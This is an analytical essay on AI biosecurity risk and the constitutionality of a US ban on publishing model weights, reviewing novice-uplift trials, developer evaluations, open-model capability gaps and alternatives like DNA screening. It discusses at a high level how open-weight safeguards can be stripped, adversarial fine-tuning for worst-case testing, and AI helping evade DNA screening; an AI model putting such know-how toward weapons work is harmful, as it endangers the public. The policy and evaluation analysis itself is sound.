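Novices with models did far better than novices without them on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult problems relevant to biological security. The study came from Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with model access could consult several models from the same generation as those in the Active Site trial.

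After adjustment for differences between people and questions, access to models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a factor of about three and a half. This is a large effect, though most answers were still wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as being 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds of a correct answer.

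On a test of practical virology questions, novices using AI models scored 27.7 percent, novices without them 5.1 percent, and experts 22.2 percent. Novices using models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts could not use AI and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so their scores may understate what they could do with more time.

The study's one exception was a long virology design problem, on which novices without models scored 58.2 percent and those with models scored 53.4 percent, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because they had given every participant the key scientific paper. If so, much of a model's value on that problem lay in finding the right source, and people who already had the source gained little. This explanation is tentative because an error in the instructions and some refusals by the models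 also affected the test.

The study has other weaknesses. Ten people without a science background answered the questions in six of the eight sets, alternating between having models and having only the internet. They produced many answers, but ten people are too few to represent novices in general. The other 47 participants had science and programming backgrounds and usually did one long coding task each.

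### Correct answers and failed experiments

Test scores had suggested that models would be very useful in a laboratory. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, one of the Active Site trial's authors recalls in a post for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. But in the trial, novices with access to o3 and similar models mostly failed to complete the central tasks.

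Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant facts. A novice looking at a failed experiment may not know which facts matter, and is also less able to recognize a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so even on computer-based tasks, novices missed some of the help the models could give.

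Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching someone do them. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. About 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image to a model, although a photograph may show a problem that a beginner cannot describe. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

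Long procedures make the problem worse because one failure can ruin all the work before it. If a novice has a 50 percent chance of completing each of five independent steps, the chance of completing all five is about 3 percent. If a model raised the chance at every step to 60 percent, the overall chance would more than double, to about 8 percent. But if its advice at one step were wrong and cut the chance there to 20 percent, the overall chance would fall below 3 percent.

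Something like this seems to have happened when participants assembled DNA, the only task on which the model group did worse. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' lab notebooks and conversations with the models. Participants first had to choose the right materials, which required analysis but no manual skill. The original study counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right ones. Many had also requested wrong ones, however, and according to the notebooks, in their last attempt only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked.

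Twelve people succeeded at the task, which is 21 percent of the 56 people but 41 percent of the 29 who chose correctly. Hands-on difficulty therefore explains fewer of the failures than it first appeared to. The 41 percent may be too high for everyone, because people who chose correctly may have been more skilled in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions better. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. That is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that novices succeed more often with the newer models.

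### How hard is it to learn laboratory skills?

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through experience and find hard to put into words. Many assessments treat a lack of it as a major obstacle to a would-be attacker. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that relying on this obstacle creates a false sense of security.

"Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk" draws on the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complicated chemical work to build a bomb, and on earlier efforts to document how to produce viruses. It uses them to identify what a person needs for a difficult technical project, and concludes that a model can put this into words. The paper also reports tests in which three models from 2024 were asked about making a known virus. It judges their guidance accurate and concludes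 that models could already guide a motivated person to develop a biological weapon.

However, nobody tried to follow the guidance, so their paper shows what the models could explain but not what a reader could do with it. The bomber's success is a single case in chemistry, which is little evidence of how many people would fail at a comparable project in biology. The Active Site trial is the more direct test, and most of its participants failed with newer models than Brent and McKelvey used.

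Their argument still has some force, because the trial's results are hard to apply to a real attempt. Participants had eight weeks and could not study outside the sessions, while a determined attacker could take years. But the organizers also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker acting alone, by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the tasks, and not asking anyone to combine them into one continuous project.

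In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their colleagues at SecureBio distinguish routine skills from expert judgment. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years of experience to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the routine skills, and point out that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022. Most of those graduates had teachers, though, so the number of degrees does not show how easily people learn alone.

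The Active Site results partly support both sides. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55 percent of the internet group managed it without a mentor or AI. This supports Jia and colleagues' view that basic skills are within reach. But only about one in six participants assembled the DNA correctly, and even fewer produced the virus, so learning some routine skills did not make the whole process easy.

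To show uplift under the sample statute, the government would need evidence that models help people learn faster or supply expert judgment that videos do not. Its defense of a ban on publishing weights would not necessarily be stronger if people can easily learn basic skills from videos.

### Are novices the right people to test?

Some critics of the trials think researchers have focused on the wrong people. Most novices are so unlikely to succeed that even a very helpful model may leave them far short of a weapon. Someone with a few years of training starts much closer, asks better questions and can recognize a bad answer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that, for these reasons, people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices.

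Almost all the evidence on trained people comes from written tasks. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more from the model than students did, but neither gain was significant. A 2025 Anthropic trial found that biologists with doctorates scored about twice as well on a virus-related planning task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In 2026, Anthropic tested 33 such biologists in connection with Claude Mythos Preview. Those with a model earned 64 percent of the points on average, compared with 37 percent for the internet-only group, but even the best plans were not fully workable. But when Esvelt (2025) asked trained biologists to assess an unfamiliar biological threat, those with models did slightly worse, partly because false answers misled them.

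As of mid-2026, no published trial had tested whether models help trained biologists in a laboratory. Such a trial could be more informative than another with novices, because more participants would finish and a difference between the groups would be easier to detect.

Novices are also worth testing. They far outnumber trained virologists, so a small increase in their success rate could add more potential attackers than a large increase among experts. And the Active Site trial found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much models helped with growing cells. But the trial admitted only people with very little laboratory experience, so it could not show how a graduate student would have done.

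People with some technical training who could not succeed without help probably matter most. A court reviewing the sample statute would have to decide whether they count as novices. If they do not, evidence about them would not support the evaluator's finding, even if they are the most likely to misuse a model.

### Which models researchers have tested

Laboratory evidence lags well behind the models that people now use. The Active Site trial, whose results appeared in February 2026, used models from mid-2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models during the eight-week trial, and the organizers added them. Zhang and colleagues tested the same generation of models in a computer-based study. Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, with roughly eight to ten novices each, found noticeable improvements in written plans for acquiring a weapon.

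No published trial appears to have put novices in a laboratory with a model released in 2026. Recent evidence comes mostly from developers' own assessments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, concludes that the underlying model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known biological or chemical weapon. The company thinks the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon, though it is somewhat uncertain. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reaches much the same conclusion.

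Other recent evaluations test a model without a human user. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6.2, quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), includes a simulation of how much laboratory work the model can do on its own. Another test has it predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND, 2026) tested whether seven models could use specialized biology software. Many scored about 80 percent on questions about which program performs a given function, but all did worse when they had to choose a program for a realistic research problem. Most could not operate the software with perfect consistency.

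Some developers are trying to make their tests more like ordinary laboratory work. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. The company notes that earlier tests used images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguous images and conflicting observations of everyday research. The new tasks are more realistic, but they still test how well a model interprets data, not whether a novice succeeds.

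### What a judge could take from each kind of study

A laboratory trial is the best evidence that a model causes people to succeed at physical work when they would otherwise fail. A judge could conclude from the Active Site trial that models from mid-2025 did not enable most novices to complete a difficult process in eight weeks. The trial does not prove that models provide no uplift, as a developer might claim. Its 85.5 percent probability of some benefit is also weak support for the government, because that figure includes benefits too small to matter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial, but a judge would have little reason to suspect bias, because the researchers registered the main measure in advance and judged the results without knowing who had used a model.

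Computer-based trials can prove that models help people without training answer questions that normally require an expert. The study by Zhang and colleagues is fairly strong evidence of that for the people it tested, but it cannot prove that they could make anything in a laboratory. To use the study that way, the government would need separate evidence connecting test scores to laboratory success, and the Active Site trial suggests that the connection is weak, at least for the mid-2025 models.

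Tests of a model without human users are more useful for ruling out a danger than for proving one. A model that cannot answer basic questions about a task is unlikely to help a novice much. But if it answers them perfectly, a judge learns only that good advice is available, not whether a novice would ask for it, understand it and carry it out. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a preprint that is mainly about this gap between test results and actual risk.

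A developer's own judgment is expert opinion. Anthropic has run tests that outsiders cannot repeat, and a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate how dangerous its product is. But a developer that keeps its weights private could benefit from rules that restrict competitors who publish theirs. "Meaningfully help" also doesn't specify how much help, so a judge would want to see the results behind the phrase and hear other experts question them.

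The government would also need forecasts to connect uplift to the chance of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would double if a repeat of the Active Site trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed. A judge should treat this estimate cautiously, because forecasters in the same survey had expected far more novices to complete the tasks than did. A fivefold effect is also well above the range that Hong and colleagues considered plausible for the models they tested, so the government would need a new trial with current models before it could rely on the forecast.

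## What publishing weights adds and what a ban would prevent

The uplift trials can show whether AI models help novices more than the internet alone, but not what one more published model would add. By the time a developer is ready to publish, a would-be attacker may be able to download a rival's model, pay for a closed one or read the same scientific papers. The marginal risk of a release is the risk with the new model available minus the risk with only the existing alternatives.

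### One release, three baselines

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 novices attempt a laboratory process and 90 would succeed with help from a new model whose developer wants to publish the weights. The number of those successes that a ban on publication would prevent depends on what the novices could use instead.

| What novices have without the new model | Successes without it | Successes it adds |
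|---|---|---|
| The internet only | 50 | 40 |
| The internet and closed models that refuse most dangerous requests | 60 | 30 |
| The internet, closed models and the open models already published | 85 | 5 |

Under section 2 of the sample statute, the evaluator would use the first row and could reasonably call an increase from 50 to 90 substantial. But a ban would prevent only five of those successes, because novices without the new model could use the open models already available.

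The last row is the right baseline for judging what a ban on this model would achieve today. But using it has a perverse effect, because once one dangerous model is published, every similar model after it looks nearly harmless. In the example, the open models already in circulation added 25 successes when they came out. A judge who looks only at the latest release would miss that larger increase.

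A closed model may also add less risk than a weaker open one, because its developer keeps control of it and can repair weak safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a repair. SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's model with its outer filters off and found that it rarely refused a set of dangerous requests. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. If OpenAI had already published the weights, the repair would have reached only the people who chose to download it.

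### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tried to estimate, before the release, how dangerous a hostile user could make them. Researchers trained gpt-oss further on tasks related to creating biological threats, letting it browse the web, and compared it with other open and closed models.

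Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of biological capability. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do in biology but would not increase it substantially.

Scores from real models illustrate the baseline problem. Two Chinese open models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, scored about as well as OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model on questions about practical biological skills and troubleshooting, so anyone who wanted that level of help could already download it. Comparing gpt-oss only with OpenAI's leading closed model would suggest that OpenAI was giving away nearly everything it kept behind safeguards, because *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points lower.

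The study's main strength is that it tested a deliberately altered model, which is what an attacker could have after publication. Showing that the original model refused would have been much less useful. Its weaknesses are that OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, and that one team's best effort sets only a lower bound on what hostile users could achieve. Most novices in the Active Site trial failed even with o3 and similar models, so most would probably have failed with gpt-oss too. That is only an inference, because a model trained specifically on dangerous tasks might help in ways o3 did not.

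The comparison is also more than a year old. It supported releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, but a model published now would have different competitors.

### Leaving dangerous material out

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Some researchers therefore try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the text it learns from.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from training data, then trained several fairly small language models (6.9 billion parameters each) on what remained. The filtered models did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, but did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material much better than models protected by earlier methods. But they could use the missing information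 when the researchers supplied it along with a question, as a search tool might.

Filtering therefore seems to reduce what a model can supply from memory but leave most of its ability to interpret documents. It could still help stop novices who don't know which documents to look for. It may not work as well on the largest models, which might reconstruct some of the missing facts from general biology. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in the study.

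Removing knowledge after training is cheaper. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a method that lowered a model's scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, while largely preserving its other abilities. According to the review, a lower score does not prove the knowledge is gone. A developer would therefore have difficulty using low scores to show that a model is safe, just as a government would have difficulty using high scores to show that one is dangerous.

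GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that leaving data out of the training of specialized biological models slows or deters misuse but doesn't block it. Researchers have partly restored missing abilities by training such models on public data. This used to take time and specialist skill, but GovAI argues that AI coding assistants now reduce the skill required.

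### What the 2026 evaluations measured

The US government has tested leading Chinese open models but has published little about how much they would help someone make a biological weapon. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers what was probably the most capable open model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese models.

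That part of the assessment measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, so a fluent wrong answer could score as well as a correct one. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* likewise tests which requests models refuse, covering 52 open and closed models. A judge could use such results to assess safeguards, but not to determine how much a novice would gain from a model.

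CAISI also gave the models olympiad questions in physics, chemistry and biology. GLM-5.2 got 74.5 percent right, compared with 79.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 83.0 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, each with a margin of error of about three points. This suggests the open model was not far behind in general science, but the questions were not about making pathogens.

In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which does not cover biology. A government defending a ban on biological grounds would need better evidence than these assessments, and its own evaluators are well placed to produce it.

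### How far open models trail

The evidence is better for hacking. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. *Open-weight models*, a collection of analyses by the research group Epoch AI, put the gap at six to seven months in October, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. The two estimates use different tests and models, so they do not show that the gap has grown since July.

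Across AI capabilities in general, Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open models were four months behind on average.

No estimate for biology is as precise. SaferAI, a nonprofit, placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind leading American models on both biological and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. AISI warns that its own cyber results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. The closed models' lead in biology may not be growing, however. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had mixed results compared with earlier models on biological tests and showed no clear advance. Progress may have slowed, or the tests may have become too easy to detect it.

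If open models are only a few months behind closed ones in biology too, people will be able to download models roughly as capable as today's best closed ones next year. Anthropic judged in September 2026 that its newest model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. With a gap of a few months, an open model might reach that level in the first half of 2027. A judge should treat this as a rough projection, because the gap was measured mostly outside biology.

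### The July 2026 dispute

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. It performed nearly as well as leading American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered measures against Chinese open models, including sanctions on companies it accused of distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Some officials also reportedly wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open models.

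Thirty-two technology companies and organizations responded on July 24 with a joint letter, summarized in Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). The signers admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks," since developers cannot control published models and modified versions are hard to trace. They opposed a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

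Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it "the most prominent holdout." Amodei then published a statement of the company's position, writing that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." He called instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

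Amodei disagreed with the letter about defense, writing that a capable model might let someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing countermeasures takes years. The letter's argument seems better suited to hacking, where a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and fix it the same day. But Anthropic presented the biological imbalance as an unconfirmed worry that testing should settle.

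Critics doubted the company's motives. A few days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had noted that companies selling access to closed models would benefit from more scrutiny of open ones. It cites critics including David Sacks, who warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition. Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) points out that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model and argues that restrictions would push developers around the world to build on foreign models.

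Their suspicion is reasonable, but many of the letter's signers also had money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model. It would be more useful to ask Anthropic what would happen to a model that failed its proposed safety test. If the developer could not publish it, the proposal would work much like the sample statute, which also bans publication only after an official evaluation. The bans Amodei rejected were on open models as a category and on their use by American businesses.

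Almost nobody in the dispute openly supported a complete ban, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that no one had admitted to leading that side. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the general case for restriction, arguing that open-weight AI makes it easier for terrorists to build biological weapons or attack infrastructure. By September, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). As of mid-October, the administration had not put the Chinese developers on its export blacklist (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, 2026).

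### An American law and Chinese weights

The sample statute would have little power over the companies that publish the strongest open models. As Hedlin notes, most of those models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and the latest from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. An American prosecutor could not easily punish a company in Beijing for posting a file on a Chinese website.

The law could still apply to American websites that distribute the files. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, an American company, and a ban would stop Hugging Face from hosting any future model that the evaluator had found dangerous. The evaluator would have to make that finding before the weights became public, because exception (d) protects weights that were already public at the time. Kimi K3 launched 11 days before the planned release of its weights. To restrict that model, the evaluator would have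 had to finish its biological tests in those 11 days, without the weights.

TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights under a license that lets people modify and redistribute them. Foreign websites could keep copies available even if American websites removed theirs.

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that a ban would burden research and cheap defensive tools while denying Chinese laboratories little. He adds that existing powers are poorly suited to imposing one. Putting a Chinese developer on the export blacklist restricts what Americans may send it, but does not stop them from downloading its free model. Stout wants the government to focus on companies that provide access to models, because those companies can see how customers use the models. This would help with closed models and hosted copies of open ones, but nobody can monitor a copy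 that an attacker runs privately.

Hedlin also argues that a ban would increase the danger. If American companies abandoned open models, Chinese ones would spread without American competition, and the United States would lose the chance to develop safer models and share its methods. The argument is persuasive for ordinary users, who might well choose a safer American model if it worked as well. But an attacker would choose the most useful model available, so safer American models would prevent misuse only if Chinese developers adopted the same safety methods.

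### If a ban only slows attackers

The government could reply that a ban need not end the danger. *Turner* requires only that a law materially relieve the harm. *Brown* treated the gaps in California's law as a reason for suspicion, but California had chosen to leave those gaps. Congress could pass a ban that covers every developer and still be unable to enforce it in China.

How many deaths a ban would prevent depends on what American developers would otherwise publish and how soon someone else would publish an equivalent. Suppose, as in the earlier example of expected harm, that a release would add 200 expected deaths a year. If an equally capable Chinese model were already available, banning the release would prevent almost none of those deaths. If a Chinese developer would publish an equivalent six months later, the ban would prevent about 100 expected deaths. If no one else would publish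 an equivalent for ten years, it would prevent 2,000.

At present, the middle case is the most favorable one the government could plausibly argue. The leading American companies keep their strongest models closed, and open models trail them by perhaps four to seven months. A ban would do the most good if one of those companies tried to publish its best model, and little good if an American developer tried to publish a model no better than GLM-5.3.

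A few months' delay could do more good than the arithmetic implies if people used the time well. AISI describes the gap in cyber capabilities as a period in which defenders can prepare. Hackers' targets can fix software in weeks, but a country needs much longer to stockpile protective equipment or develop a vaccine, so a six-month delay might end before most biological defenses were ready. The government would have a stronger case if a ban delayed every new generation of models, because keeping attackers permanently six months behind would prevent some harm every year.

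An international agreement would change the comparison more than any domestic law could. Anthropic acknowledges that safety testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. The government could argue that the United States has to restrict its own developers before it can ask China to do the same. Hedlin predicts instead that China would see such a proposal as a trick if American companies had no strong open models to give up. Neither prediction is supported by much evidence, and a court would probably hesitate to uphold a speech restriction because it might help with future negotiations.

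### *McCullen* and less restrictive alternatives

Even if a ban would reduce the harm, the government would have to explain why it could not reduce it with less damage to speech. The Supreme Court set out this requirement for intermediate scrutiny in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014). Massachusetts had made it a crime to stand on a public road or sidewalk within 35 feet of an abortion clinic's entrance, with exceptions for patients, staff and people passing by. Eleanor McCullen, who used quiet conversation to try to dissuade women from having abortions, could no longer get close enough to talk to many of them.

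All nine justices agreed that the law was invalid. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five, accepted that it was content-neutral and that the state had good reason to keep entrances clear. However, the state could have enforced its laws against obstruction and harassment, or obtained court orders against the people causing trouble. It claimed to have tried these measures without success, but could not name a single prosecution under the relevant laws in 17 years. Most of its evidence of crowding came from one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings, but the law applied across the state.

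Roberts wrote that a government has to show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail, "not simply that the chosen route is easier." The government does not have to choose the least restrictive measure, but it must have seriously tried the obvious alternatives, or considered them and rejected them for good reasons.

Trying alternatives first is harder when failure could cause a pandemic. Massachusetts could prosecute a few people for blocking a doorway and see whether the crowds thinned, but Congress could not wait for an attack to learn whether a milder policy had failed. It could still test parts of that policy safely. Inspectors can check whether companies catch suspicious DNA orders, and researchers can measure what information a filtered model can still provide. *McCullen* gives the government a strong reason to collect such results before turning to a ban.

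### Screening, filtering, delay and punishment

DNA-synthesis screening is the alternative that interferes least with speech. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This can stop an attacker who needs to buy genetic material, whether the attacker's advice came from an American model, a Chinese one or a textbook. It would not stop someone who found a supplier that did not screen or obtained a pathogen another way. AI could also help people evade the checks, and *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests models on biological tasks, recommends limiting that ability in all models. Screening may therefore work best alongside some restrictions on what models can do.

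A law that required developers to filter their training data would let them keep publishing. It might stop a novice who relies on the model to learn what to look for, but it would not stop someone who can find the missing material and give it to the model. Filtering could also make models less useful to vaccine researchers. *ABC-Bench* mentions that developers could reduce this problem by leaving the most dangerous abilities out of widely available models and giving approved researchers separate access to them. Like a ban, a filtering rule would bind American developers but not Chinese ones. Developers might also object that the government was telling them what their models may learn, which raises separate free speech questions.

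In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that selected security partners tested the model in the meantime and that Z.ai then published the weights. The delay gave defenders some notice but did not remove the model's hacking ability. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

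The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes longer and more predictable delays. Leading companies would publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. In exchange, they would receive protection from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. A delay could last until equally capable open models were available elsewhere, when the marginal risk of publishing would be small. It would burden speech less than a permanent ban, although it might have the same effect on a developer whose model kept failing the evaluation.

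Penalties for misuse would punish the person who tries to build a weapon rather than the publisher. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court said the normal way to deter a crime is to punish the person who commits it. Developing a biological weapon is already a federal crime, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. The threat of prison may discourage someone curious or reckless, and the law lets police intervene before an attack if they learn of the preparations. But that threat would do little to deter someone willing to die, and a conviction after a pandemic would come too late to prevent the harm.

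Investigators might have more chances to intervene if they could trace AI-generated designs. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes proposals to embed a hidden mark in biological sequences that AI tools design. Researchers have tested these marks only on computers. It is unclear whether the marks would survive deliberate alteration or whether they would affect how the sequences function.

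Neither these measures nor a ban would stop every attacker. Screening and criminal penalties also apply to people who use Chinese models, against whom a ban is weakest. The government would have its best argument for adding a ban if a model were well ahead of every open rival and its help would let an attacker get past the other safeguards.

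## Testing the sample ban against each standard

Whether the sample statute survived in court would depend on the standard the judges applied and the evidence the government had. To compare the standards, suppose an American company wants to publish a new model's weights for anyone to download. The federal evaluator finds that the model would make a novice substantially more able to produce a pandemic pathogen, so section 2 forbids publication, and the company sues. The model is about six months ahead of every open rival, so a ban would delay public access to a model this capable by about that long.

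The government might have any of four records:

- **Public studies:** the research available today, plus the evaluator's tests of the company's model.
- **Replicated trial:** a laboratory trial, repeated by a second team, in which an open model gives novices large uplift.
- **Classified assessment:** a secret intelligence report that officials summarize in a public affidavit.
- **Traced attack:** a real attack in which investigators find that the attacker relied on an open model.

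The government would also have the public studies in the last three cases. The table shows the more likely winner under each standard, with a confidence level in brackets. High confidence means about nine in ten, moderate about three in four, and low about six in ten. These are rough judgments, since no court has decided such a case.

| Record | *Brown* | *Turner* | *Holder* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public studies | Developer (high) | Developer (low) | Government (low) |
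| Replicated trial | Developer (low) | Government (moderate) | Government (high) |
| Classified assessment | Developer (high) | Developer (low) | Government (moderate) |
| Traced attack | Government (moderate) | Government (high) | Government (high) |

Each column assumes the court has chosen its standard, though a court would probably not choose *Holder*. The table also leaves out the separate objection to prior restraints, which would make every result worse for the government.

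### Today's public studies

The government's best argument would combine several kinds of evidence. Models greatly improved novices' written answers to hard biology questions, and Anthropic has judged that its recent models could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training. The evaluator's tests would show how the company's own model compares. A reasonable legislator could infer that a model better than any in the published trials would also help in a laboratory.

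The company would answer with the Active Site trial, in which slightly fewer people finished the central tasks with models than without them. It would add that nobody has published a similar trial of a 2026 model, and that Congress could have paid for one before making publication a crime.

Under *Brown*, the company should win easily, because the government bears the risk of uncertainty. The case is much closer under *Turner*. The government has a plausible account of the danger and real evidence for part of it, but little evidence connecting good written answers with success in a laboratory. That resembles the record that fell short in *Turner I*, though a judge who thought *Turner II* had relaxed the test could rule for the government.

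A court might also send the case back for more evidence, as the justices did in 1994. The must-carry rules stayed in force during the 18 months that followed. If the ban on publishing weights also stayed in force that long, the delay would be three times the model's six-month lead, and the government would have achieved most of what it wanted without a ruling in its favor.

The result under *Holder* is also close. The government could offer findings and an official's judgment, much as it did in 2010. But the company could point to a careful experiment that found no clear effect, while the officials in *Holder* faced no contrary study.

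### A replicated trial

Suppose two independent teams each recruit 300 novices, giving half of them an open-weight model and the other half only internet access. In both trials, 40 percent of the group with the model produce a harmless virus, compared with 10 percent of the internet-only group. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap that large, and the gap would be well above anything the Active Site results suggest for the mid-2025 models.

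The government could now prove by experiment that a model causes novices to succeed at difficult laboratory work. Its lawyers would argue that the *Brown* majority found this kind of experiment missing, and that success in the laboratory is much closer to the harm than the word puzzles in *Brown* were to violence.

The company's best reply is that the ban could not apply to the one model that the government had proved dangerous. The model in the trial is already public, so exception (d) of the sample statute protects it. The government would need the evaluator's tests to show that the company's newer model would add to that danger.

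The trial also could not measure how many people would attempt an attack. If one person a decade made a serious attempt, and the trial's success rates carried over to a real weapon, the model would raise the chance of a successful attack in a given year from about 1 percent to 4 percent. If one person a century tried, the chance would rise from about 0.1 percent to 0.4 percent, which is the same fourfold increase but a tenth of the risk.

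The decision under *Brown* could therefore go either way, depending partly on whether the judge thought an attacker's own choice made the causal link indirect. A judge who found causation proved would then consider alternatives to the ban. Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to show that better DNA-synthesis screening could not prevent the misuse. Such a trial would not normally test whether novices could get past screening, because the organizers would supply the genetic material. For these reasons, the table favors the developer only slightly.

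Under *Turner*, the government only has to draw a reasonable inference from the trial to the company's model, and judges would accept a reasonable estimate by Congress of the number of attackers. The government could still lose if it had never seriously considered screening, because *McCullen* requires it to explain why obvious alternatives would fail. A court applying *Holder* would have much better evidence than the justices had in 2010.

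### A classified assessment

Now suppose the government has no new trial, but an official swears that a foreign extremist group has been seeking AI help with a pathogen. The official adds that intelligence agencies think the company's model would probably let the group succeed, but the underlying report stays secret.

The affidavit makes two claims, one about what the group is planning and one about whether the model would let it succeed. The government deserves more deference on the first. Outside scientists could investigate the second, but only if they knew what task the agencies had in mind. The company would argue that it cannot rebut a conclusion without having seen the basis for it.

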